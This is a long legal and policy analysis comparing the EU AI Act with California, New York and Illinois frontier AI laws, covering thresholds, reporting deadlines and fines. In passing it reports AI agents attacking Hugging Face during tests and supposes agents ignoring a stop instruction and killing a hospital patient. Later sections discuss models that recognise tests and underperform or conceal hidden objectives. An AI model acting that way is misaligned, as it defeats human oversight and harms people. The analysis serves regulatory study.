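The newest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, December 6, 2026), relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had asked for more detail about the breaches and asked whether they affected any organizations based in the EU. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so the Commission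 has not yet accused either company of breaking the Act.

### Whether the AI Act covers an unreleased model

Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and lawyers have argued that the Commission cannot act on them because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research before release. If they are right, Article 55 did not yet apply to OpenAI's research model. OpenAI's description of the model as "internal-only" supports this argument because it suggests that the company was not about to sell it.

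People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The best support for this reading in the Act's text is Article 55's mention of risks from a model's *development*, since that word would add very little if the duty began only at release. The Commission could also cite the early notification rule in Article 52 and recital 97's statement on internal use.

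The Commission could also point out that the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in "real world conditions." The agents did end up acting in the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its test inside one. A better argument is that attacking Hugging Face was not part of the test, so an exemption for testing should not cover it. OpenAI could reply that its alleged mistake, failing to make the test environment secure enough, was still a mistake in how it ran its research.

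GPT-5.6 Sol strengthens the Commission's position because it was apparently already on the market in July, so an exemption for activity before a model's release does not obviously cover it. OpenAI might answer that it never sold the version it tested, which had the safety filters switched off. That answer is weak because the Code of Practice calls for providers to test the versions of their released models that have the fewest safeguards. Sol's smaller part in the attack is a more serious difficulty for the Commission, which would have to show what OpenAI should have done differently about Sol in particular.

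How the laws apply to the research model may depend on whether OpenAI was developing it for release. This is a poor way to decide whether a dangerous test needs precautions, since Hugging Face faced the same attack either way. It also gives companies a reason to describe their strongest models as research projects for as long as possible.

OpenAI could also object to a fine for what it did in July, because the break-in happened three weeks before the Commission could enforce providers' duties. The Commission might avoid that dispute by basing a fine on failures that continued after August 2, or on a misleading answer to one of its requests.

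Coverage also determines whether OpenAI had to report the attack to the AI Office. If the exemption applies, it did not have to, but Herbosch argues that it did. OpenAI has signed the Code, which allows five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so its report may have been due before SB 53's 15 days would have run out.

California's SB 53 avoids this dispute because it covers risk from a frontier model's "development, storage, use, or deployment," so OpenAI could not escape its duties by showing that a model was unreleased. The EU could adopt similar wording only by amending the Act. Until then, the dispute may reach the Court of Justice if OpenAI or Anthropic challenges the result of an investigation.

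## How the definitions of catastrophic harm and the covered models compare

A frontier AI law applies to a disaster only if the law addresses that kind of harm and covers the model that contributed to it. California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk the same way, so the same harms qualify under all three laws. The result is often different under the EU's definition of systemic risk.

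### Four invented events

Suppose a company with billions of dollars in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the United States and Europe, so that both the state laws and the AI Act cover it. Before release, the company foresees four events in the EU that the model might contribute to. The table shows whether the size and kind of each event would require the company to treat the risk of it as catastrophic or systemic.

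| Event | State laws: catastrophic risk | EU: systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| An unsupervised model carries out a cyberattack that does $600 million in damage | Fails: the damage is not "more than" $1 billion | Passes: "significant impact" through harm to public security |
| A human directs the same attack | Fails twice: the amount, and "no meaningful human oversight" | Passes for the same reason |
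| A model manipulates millions of voters and nobody dies | Fails: manipulation is not on the list of conduct, and there are no casualties or property damage | Passes: harm to "society as a whole", if the risk is "specific to" the most capable models |
| A model gives expert help with a pathogen that injures 60 people | Passes, if more than 50 of the injuries are "serious" | Passes: "significant impact" through harm to public health |

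The unsupervised cyberattack, which causes a $600 million loss, meets every part of the state definition except the minimum amount of damage. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack because its threshold was $500 million. In the EU, the Code of Practice always requires companies to assess four risks, including cyber offense, and a loss of this size would probably count as significant.

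A cyberattack directed by a human would fall outside the state definition even if it did $6 billion in damage, although the victims' losses and the model's contribution might be the same as in an unsupervised attack. Legislators may have left these attacks out because criminal law already deals with hackers, though the same reasoning would exclude a model that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, which the definition includes. The boundary is also unclear. If a hacker picks a target, types one instruction and returns two days later, a court would have to decide whether that was "meaningful" oversight.

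Manipulating voters does not meet the state definition, however many people it affects. It meets the EU definition more easily if the model held long, personal conversations with each voter than if it wrote thousands of crude posts. Much older models can write crude posts, so the company could argue that this risk is not specific to the most capable ones. The EU definition also requires an impact on the EU market, which a campaign aimed only at voters in Ohio might not have. The state definition does not specify where the victims must be.

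In the pathogen case, if 12 of the 60 people recover after a day in bed, only 48 count as seriously injured and the event does not meet the state definition. It might also not meet the definition if the attacker released the pathogen in three cities on different days, because the harm must come from a "single incident." The EU definition requires no such counting, and the AI Act's recitals name biological weapons as an example of systemic risk.

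### Where nine frameworks agree and differ

CSIS compared six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU Code, the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk reduction. They differ in which companies, models, risks and harms they cover.

All six state bills define catastrophic harm to include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. California's SB 53 was the first to add loss of control, and the Massachusetts bill, the Illinois Act and the final version of New York's RAISE Act followed it. Only the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. SB 1047 would have placed some duties on the operators of computing clusters, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers.

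CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any state law. The four events support that conclusion, but CSIS's comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference in harms. It compares the states' definition of catastrophic risk with the EU's definition of a serious incident, which determines what a company must report after an incident. One death can make an incident reportable in the EU, but a risk of one death is not necessarily a systemic risk. The comparison also describes the state thresholds as deaths "and" damage, although the statutes require only one of the two and count serious injuries as well as deaths, which is why the pathogen case meets the state definition.

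The shared numbers are weak evidence that 50 casualties and $1 billion are the right thresholds. According to CSIS, the frameworks are similar largely because the same companies, academics and advocacy groups worked on all of them. The states also copied one another's text.

### What a numerical threshold gains and loses

With a numerical threshold, companies, prosecutors and judges know where the law stops, and officials can't gradually extend a law on disasters to every harmful thing a chatbot does. Similarly, the consultant Mark Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, considers a test that a court can enforce far more useful than voluntary principles.

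Most of this certainty comes after the event, because nobody can predict before a model's release whether an attack will do $600 million or $1.2 billion in damage. Suppose a company expects a typical attack with its model to do $600 million in damage, but sees a one-in-five chance that the damage would exceed $1 billion. The larger attack is foreseeable, so the company probably has to address it, and the same safeguards would also work against the smaller one. The threshold therefore excludes fewer risks from a company's planning than the table suggests. It matters more when officials decide whether a past event qualifies.

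The largest gap in these definitions is harm that builds up slowly. If an unsupervised model extorted one hospital a week and each disruption killed two patients, 80 people would die in 40 weeks, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. The numerical thresholds also leave out harms other than casualties and property damage, such as a stolen election.

A moral objection gained prominence in October 2026, when the draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress became public. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the draft used the states' figures as the condition for blocking a model. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said this let technology firms "dictate acceptable body counts" and put a price on human life. Neely replies that a threshold for government intervention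 does not declare smaller harms acceptable. Murdering 49 people is still a crime, and the families can still sue. Neely makes a better objection, which is that companies that write their own rules tend to choose standards they can meet.

In the state laws, these figures mainly determine what a company must write about and report, while in Anthropic's draft the same figures determine when the government can ask a court to stop a model. A high threshold is easier to justify for stopping a model, because doing so harms the company and its customers. Writing a risk summary takes little work, so the states could lower their figures without adding much burden.

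The EU's open wording avoids these gaps and lets officials respond to new kinds of harm without waiting for a new law. But it makes it harder for companies to predict what counts as "significant." It also gives officials more room to overreach, especially on manipulation, where they might treat persuasive political speech they dislike as a danger to society. The AI Office is small, and a broad definition could spread its attention over too many problems.

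The Code reduces the uncertainty by naming four risks and requiring companies to set measurable tiers for them. The tiers are based on what a model can do rather than on a casualty count, so a company can test for them before anyone is harmed. The drawback is that each company sets its own tiers.

### Which models count

Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the states' threshold of 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but below the states', so the EU's threshold covered roughly six times as many models. The counts rely on outside estimates because developers rarely publish how many operations they used in training.

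The total also depends on what a law counts. The states and the EU both add later training to the original run, but only the EU expressly counts the computation used to generate private training data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the main run, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 to generate training data:

without generated data: 8 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 9.5 × 10^25

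with generated data: 9.5 × 10^25 + 1 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26

The model counts as a frontier model in the three states only under the second total, but both totals are far above the EU threshold.

Updates can also raise a model above the compute threshold. If a first version took 7 × 10^25 operations and the developer built two updates on it, each using another 2 × 10^25, the second update would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The states would treat it as a frontier model even though no single round of training reached the threshold.

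Distillation works in the opposite direction. A company could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house, and use its outputs to train a smaller model with 5 × 10^25. The EU does not count the larger model's training toward the smaller one's total, and no state law clearly does. The smaller model would be above the EU threshold but below the state one. The company would still have duties under state law for the larger model, but it could sell the smaller one without a transparency report.

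### A strong model and little revenue

A hypothetical start-up has raised $6 billion and spent $2 billion of it on research in the past year. It has earned only $30 million since it was founded. It uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that matches the best on the market.

Under the state laws, the company is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents. It does not need a safety framework or, in Illinois, an audit, and it faces no civil penalties under California's or New York's Act. In the EU, it must meet every duty in Article 55 once it puts the model on the market. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill in the US House, would place it in the lowest tier because of its revenue, despite its spending.

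If a technology company with $50 billion in revenue bought the start-up, the states would count the two companies' revenue together, making the start-up a large developer. If the start-up stayed independent and earned $700 million in 2027, it would not become a large developer until 2028, because the laws use the previous calendar year's revenue. It could therefore sell one of the world's strongest models for most of 2027 without a framework.

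Suppose the start-up had trained an equally strong model more efficiently, with 6 × 10^25 operations. If it had no other model above the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer and would have no duties under the state laws, but its EU duties would stay the same.

The revenue test is meant to spare companies that cannot afford the paperwork, but it can also spare a company that has raised $6 billion. CSIS describes an abandoned clause of SB 53 that might have helped. It would have required the Attorney General to send the legislature a proposal if they found that less well-resourced developers, or ones well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The legislature would then have had to pass a new law to extend the duties to those developers. This would have been slower than the European Commission's power to designate a model directly, but it would have given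 California a regular way to notice the problem.

### What Anthropic's figures mean for each law

A disclosure from Anthropic makes the efficient start-up more plausible. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the disclosure as saying that many "used considerably less" and relays a clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning.

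Willison (2025) relayed a March 2025 statement from Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model, but that future models would be much bigger. Better training methods have since produced much of the improvement that larger runs were expected to bring. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one run.

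"Most" still leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more than 10^26 operations. The state laws cover a company as soon as it has started training one model above the threshold, so if Nesov is right, Anthropic is a large frontier developer and needs a safety framework. But the duties tied to a particular model apply only to models above the threshold. Anthropic could release a highly capable Claude model below it without a transparency report, though it might publish one voluntarily. If that model escaped control and injured someone, the event would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53.

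The computation totals that count under state law could be higher than Anthropic's figures. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's figures as the computation used in a single training run, while the states add up the runs when a developer builds one model on another. Nesov thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI probably continue training earlier models instead of always starting again. Some Claude models whose latest run used under 10^26 operations might therefore count as frontier models under the state laws.

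The disclosure changes less in the EU. A Claude model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is below the American threshold but is four times the European one. A model avoids the EU's presumption of systemic risk only if it uses at most a tenth of the American figure, and the Commission can still designate it even then. This margin may not last, however. If the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 8 × 10^25 operations today would take about 9 × 10^24 in two years, which is below the European threshold. The Commission would then have to designate the leading models one by one.

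The safety duties in South Korea's AI Basic Act have three conditions, and 10^26 operations is only the first, so the disclosure makes it more likely that those duties will keep applying to few models or none. The problem is most serious for the FRONTIER Act, because officials could not lower its 10^26 threshold and states could not require risk disclosures from developers below it. If more companies can reach the frontier without crossing 10^26, no American rules of this kind would cover some of the strongest models.

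The 10^26 threshold still identifies some companies that can afford enormous training runs, but it no longer reliably identifies the most capable models.

### A lower threshold combined with spending

In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review the criteria every year. The start-up with $30 million in revenue would be covered because of its spending, even if it used only 6 × 10^25 operations.

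David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objects to a proposed threshold of 10^25 operations. In October he warned that Anthropic's draft bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley," according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he argued on November 30 that the costs would fall hardest on smaller firms. The article puts the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

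Four days later, Kaplan disclosed that several of the leading models were less than ten times above it. The worry about small firms is more reasonable, but the revenue and spending tests in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of them. That worry would become more reasonable as the industry grows, because the framework adjusts the $500 million figure only for inflation.

Spending has one clear advantage over the size of a training run, which is that a company at the frontier is likely to spend heavily even if each final run is small. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it to run experiments, generate data and do reinforcement learning. A Michigan bill uses spending in this way. According to CSIS, it would cover a model that cost over $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on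 models in the previous year. CSIS thinks the aim was to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reportedly cost only $6 million.

But spending does not show whether a model is dangerous. A company could spend $1 billion on AI for sorting parcels, while a small laboratory might build a dangerous model cheaply by copying published methods. Spending is a reasonable way to decide which companies can bear the duties, but lawmakers still need another way to decide which models the duties should cover.

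### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do is the most direct way to measure its danger. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices try to complete a simulation of the core steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without it. A law could cover any model that raised the novices' success rate by more than a set amount. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense over time, as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

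A company cannot run such a test before the model exists, so duties that begin before training need some other trigger. The company would also have to test its model to find out whether the law required testing, and a company that wanted to avoid the law would have a reason to run the test badly.

The science of testing capabilities is also unsettled. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them. More recently, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models that recognize a test and underperform would make measurement harder still. These problems are a stronger argument against using a capability test as the only trigger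 than against the EU's approach, in which tests can bring in a model that the computing threshold misses.

### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed another measure in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its main training run and before reinforcement learning. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

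loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one-quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4; lower is better for both. The proposal was for companies to adopt limits themselves, but a legislature could use the same measure as a threshold. Unlike a count of operations, this measure reflects improvements in training methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubted that it was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing power alone.

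Kaplan values loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. It misses what models learn through reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

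A rule that covered models with a loss below 0.89 would have caught GPT-4.5 and missed o3, the more capable model.

Developers could also easily make their loss look worse, for example by changing how training ends. This need not make the product worse, since customers do not pay for low loss. A combined capability score is harder to manipulate, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

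The third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. In Anthropic's automated audits, misbehavior scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four recent models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest. This evidence is preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the most likely to detect that it was being tested. It is also more relevant to a cap on development than to a threshold that only triggers duties, since a company would have less reason to redesign its models to avoid those duties.

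According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Officials would have more information about a model, but most of it would be available only after training. A law that imposes duties earlier would still need a threshold that a company can calculate from its plans, such as computing power or spending.

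## How the duties before release, the reporting and the penalties compare

A hypothetical developer releases a new model on Monday, January 31, 2028. By then, every duty in the three state laws and the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models will apply, assuming nobody amends or preempts them first. The developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the American and European thresholds. It has released frontier models before and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It settled its training plan on June 1, 2027, and its staff began using the model on November 1.

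### From the training plan to the release

| Date | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| By June 15, 2027 | Nothing for this model | Notify the Commission that the model will pass the threshold |
| During training | Follow the published framework | Follow the framework that the AI Office already has, and run quick tests at set points |
| From November 1 | Send each state a summary of risk from internal use, every three months by default | Keep using the model only if its risks are acceptable |
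| By January 3, 2028 | No minimum time for testing | Give evaluators the near-final model, if they need the Code's example of 20 business days |
| January 31, release | Publish a transparency report with summaries of the risk assessments | Give the AI Office a Model Report, or an interim version |
| By February 21 | Nothing | Send the full Model Report, if the first was interim |
| By July 31 | More summaries of risk from internal use | Update the Model Report |
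| During 2028 | Review the framework; hire an auditor for Illinois | Keep monitoring the model; have independent evaluators test it again |

EU officials learn of the model more than seven months before its release. State officials may first learn of it from a summary of risk from internal use. But the public can start using the model before any official has seen the full test results.

New York and Illinois also require a current disclosure statement. If the developer filed both statements on January 1, 2027, it must renew the Illinois one by January 1, 2028, and the New York one by January 1, 2029. Neither Act requires the statement to list the developer's models, so officials may learn nothing about the new model from the filings.

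METR notes that the Code calls for independent evaluation of a company's most capable models at least every six months. The states have no equivalent, since Illinois's annual audit covers only procedures.

### Which documents the public sees

The states make most of the main documents public, while the EU keeps most of them confidential.

| Document | What the public sees | What officials receive |
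|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The states' version, with redactions; an EU summary only if necessary | The unredacted EU version goes to the AI Office |
| Transparency report | All of it, with redactions | Nothing more |
| Model Report | A summary only if necessary | The full report goes to the AI Office |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Nothing | All three states receive them |
| Disclosure statement | The company's name on a list | New York and Illinois receive the full statement |
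| Illinois audit | A summary and a redacted report | The same redacted report |
| Incident reports | At most an anonymous yearly summary | The states and the AI Office receive the reports |

The developer can reuse several of these documents across states. A single compliance program can serve all three, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring. On the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, OpenAI released a framework designed to match the three laws. One system card can also serve as the transparency report in all three states if its risk summaries are machine-readable, as Illinois requires.

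A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California and Illinois. To use the same document in the EU, the developer would have to add measurable risk tiers, forecasts of future abilities and a section on harmful manipulation. But state law requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so if it published the EU version in the states, three attorneys general could enforce promises written for the AI Office. Its lawyers might prefer to give the AI Office a long confidential document and publish a shorter one for the states.

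Delaney and colleagues designed a single report on companies' internal use of their models to meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. Illinois has since adopted much the same requirement as California. The report would put evidence about misuse by employees in a confidential annex, because a public description of a company's defenses could help a malicious employee get around them.

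### Keeping a promise and controlling a risk

The state laws require developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk and follow it. The EU AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate the risk, and lets a regulator test the result.

Suppose a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards if the model breaks into a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. In the developer's tests, the model succeeds in 40% of attempts, so the developer releases it without those safeguards and reports the figure accurately. The developer has followed its framework, so the states have no violation to pursue, even if their own experts consider 40% far too dangerous.

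The European Commission's AI Office can go further. It can request the test records under Article 91 of the AI Act, stating its purpose and a deadline, and can then request access to the model and run its own tests. If a developer honestly reports a 40% success rate and the Commission's experts reach 70% by connecting the model to better hacking tools, the Commission could still conclude that the developer assessed the risk badly or did too little to reduce it.

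The California Legislature knew that disclosure had limits. It wrote in the findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care," which the Act encourages but does not require.

### Who can stop the model

None of the four laws requires approval before release. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement, and Illinois has the same rule. Neither Act requires officials to decide whether the model is safe before accepting the statement.

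Only the EU has a specific power to take a model off the market after release. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission "request" that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate." The Commission can request better safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, so the Commission could argue that it may act in an emergency before finishing an evaluation.

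The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with a request, but a fine may not be enough to make it comply. European Commission text for Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which usually grow until a company obeys, but the clause that creates the penalties provides only for fines. A very profitable company might pay a fine and keep its model on sale, though it would risk further fines.

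To stop the model, a state attorney general would have to use another law that lets a court block it, as California is trying to do in its case against OpenAI. The developer can withdraw the model voluntarily, and its own framework may require it to.

### One incident on every clock

At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 6, 2028, the developer learns that agents running on its model have ignored an instruction to stop and have spread through a German hospital's network. They have permanently destroyed some of the hospital's systems, and a patient has died. The agents are still active in other hospitals.

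This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because loss of control of a frontier model has caused a death. The definition does not require the victim to be in the United States. The event is also a serious incident under the EU AI Act.

| Deadline | Where | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 7, 9 a.m. | All three states | Warn the police or another suitable authority, because more people may die |
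| Wednesday, March 8 | EU | Send the AI Office an initial report on the disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday, March 9, 9 a.m. | New York and Illinois | Report the incident to the state |
| Tuesday, March 21 | California | Report the incident to Cal OES |

The two-day EU deadline applies because the damage to the hospital is serious and irreversible. If the hospital could restore everything from backups, the first EU deadline would probably be March 11, five days after the developer learned of a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code allows ten days to report a death, which makes that deadline March 16.

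The reporting periods can also start at different times. Suppose the engineers have strong evidence of the model's role on March 6 but confirm it only on March 13. In New York and Illinois, the period starts when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief," and under the Code a reasonably likely connection is enough. California's period starts with "discovering" the incident, so the developer could argue that it discovered nothing until March 13, which would move California's deadline to March 28.

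The EU also requires more follow-up. If the developer files its first report on March 8 and the incident remains unresolved, an update is due by April 5. If the incident ends on May 1, a final report analyzing its causes is due by June 30. The state laws let the developer amend its report but do not require it to explain later why the incident happened, though New York's office could add such a rule.

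Another difference, METR points out, is that companies that sign the Code must tell downstream businesses and users how to report incidents. A hospital using the model, for example, might notice something the developer missed. The state laws let anyone report an incident but do not require developers to tell customers how.

Official information may reach the public slowly. California and New York must each produce an anonymized summary of incidents by January 2029, almost ten months after the death, and Illinois must produce its first by the same date.

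### The maximum fine

If the developer never reports the hospital incident, it violates all four laws. The maximum EU fine is 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous financial year:

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York | $1 million | $3 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $3 million |
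| EU | About $600 million | About $600 million |

The developer earns $1 million in about 26 minutes and $600 million in about 11 days. If all three states imposed their maximum penalty for the same failure, it would owe $3 million. It would take 87 violations, each punished to the limit in every state, for the combined state penalties to exceed the EU maximum for one violation.

These limits affect what a company gains by breaking the rules. If a developer could earn an extra $100 million by skipping a month of promised tests, doing so would be profitable even if it were sure to pay a $3 million penalty. A $600 million fine would make skipping the tests unprofitable if the chance of receiving it were greater than one in six, but the Commission could impose a much smaller fine.

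A state penalty can also hurt a company indirectly, because a court finding that the company lied about safety could frighten customers and investors and might help someone else sue. But a company that doesn't expect much bad publicity has little to fear from the penalty itself.

### The argument for disclosure

A disclosure law can start quickly because the state does not have to decide how much risk is acceptable or build a testing laboratory. SB 53 took effect three months after Governor Newsom signed it. Enforcement of the EU AI Act against model providers began two years after the Act entered into force, and experts spent part of that time writing the Code.

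Disclosure also costs companies less, partly because many already publish frameworks. According to the California Legislature, this had become industry practice among the major developers, but not all gave consistent or sufficient information. A law can hold those that fell short to the same standard without making careful companies start again.

Public documents let many people look for mistakes, as the Midas Project and SaferAI did with companies' frameworks. In the EU, officials receive much more information, but if they overlook a problem, outsiders may not have the documents to notice it.

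Readers can compare one document with another, but they cannot check either against the model. SB 53's findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting," yet the Act sets no common format for test results. If one company reports novices' success rates and another reports experts' opinions, even a careful reader may not be able to tell which model is more dangerous.

### The argument for supervision

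A supervisor can check the model itself. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules for the AI Act would have let the Commission inspect model weights, the infrastructure that hosts them, and source code. Such access might reveal a danger that the company's own tests missed and that reading the company's documents could not reveal.

It also gives officials leverage before they punish anyone. A developer that knows the AI Office may repeat its tests has a reason to do them properly. If the Office finds a problem, the threat of a large fine or of having the model withdrawn can persuade the company to fix it without years in court.

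All this requires skilled staff, and the AI Office may have too few. Crowell & Moring cites a projection that about 30 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. More efficient training may make those figures too high, but a regulator that examined every model closely would still need more staff.

The EU also depends on one supervisor. JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over the rules for general-purpose models and acts through the AI Office. If the Office is overloaded or yields to political pressure, no national regulator can enforce those rules instead. In the United States, three attorneys general can each sue the same developer, so it matters less if one doesn't act.

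Supervision is still the better answer to the central problem, which is that a company may be honestly wrong about its model. Publication is a useful check on both the supervisor and the company, and the EU could have more of it without giving up any of its powers. For example, it could publish a short account of each evaluation it carries out, without details that would help an attacker.

### Whether tests can support the safety claims

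Both approaches rely heavily on *behavioral tests*, which examine how a model responds to questions or tasks. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that these tests cannot support some of the most important safety claims.

A test can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a secure network, by getting the model to do it. Showing that a model lacks something, such as a hidden objective, is much harder, because a model that conceals its objective during every test produces the same results as a model that never had one.

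How much a clean result tells us depends on how well the model can hide. Say that evaluators start with a 5% suspicion that a model has a hidden objective, and that their tests would expose one half the time. A clean result then lowers the chance to about 2.6%:

(0.05 × 0.5) ÷ (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95) ≈ 0.026

If the model recognizes every test and always hides its objective, the chance stays at 5%. Real models probably fall between these cases, but Bengio and colleagues have found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

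Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 laws, agreements and voluntary frameworks. For each, they asked how much model access an outsider would need to check the claims, and how much evaluators normally get. They concluded that better access arrangements could partly close the gap between the two for Article 55. They rated SB 53 worse, because checking its claims about catastrophic ability would take a kind of access that independent evaluators do not have at scale.

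The paper's ratings depend partly on judgment, and only four of the 21 were checked against the original legal text. The paper also wrongly includes civil penalties among the parts of SB 1047 that SB 53 dropped. More importantly, SB 53 requires an honest summary of the developer's assessments, not proof that its model has no hidden objective. The criticism therefore applies more to what readers conclude from a reassuring summary than to whether a company has complied.

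One alternative is to examine the model's internal activity with a *linear probe*, a simple statistical tool for detecting a property such as deception. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Rare deception would still be hard to find at these rates. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 97% of them would flag about 97 deceptive responses and 999 honest ones in every 100,000.

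They also cite an exercise in which teams searched for a model's hidden objective. Teams that had both the data and tools for examining the model's internals did much better than a team without access to the data. The data may have helped as much as the tools, so the exercise is stronger evidence for giving evaluators more access than for any particular method.

Defenders of behavioral testing reply that regulators do not need certainty. Aviation regulators accept structured arguments that the chance of failure is low enough, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than anyone understands how frontier models fail. Their answer is convincing for hidden objectives, but less so for a question such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, because evaluators can remove the model's safeguards, train it further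 on the task and watch novices try to use it. A model could still underperform on purpose, but repeated failures to help under those conditions would be meaningful evidence that it lacks the ability.

Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests are often adequate for narrower claims. They also accept that methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to replace those tests and might be just as fragile. They propose a voluntary trial that would combine three kinds of internal evidence. Independent evaluators would repeat each result inside a secure computing environment so that the developer could keep its weights secret, though current secure environments cannot handle the largest models well.

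The EU is better placed to use such methods if they improve, because the Commission can already request technical access to a model, while state officials would need new powers. In the meantime, developers in both places can word their claims more carefully. For example, a developer can say that its tests found no sign of a hidden objective, if that is what they found. If it published the claim that the model has no hidden objective, it would be claiming more than tests can show, and it could be accused of misleading the public about catastrophic risk unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

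### What victims can recover

None of the four laws compensates the people a model harms. The New York and Illinois laws expressly create no private right to sue over a violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties. Illinois's penalties go to a fund connected with the Attorney General's office. The family of the patient who died in the German hospital would receive none of this money and, under the AI Act, no share of an EU fine.

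Victims would have to rely on ordinary liability law. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, may help victims in Europe. The state laws leave existing remedies in place, so American victims could sue for negligence, but they might have to prove that the developer was careless and that this caused the harm. New York's Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible, such as a hospital or a company that set up AI agents.

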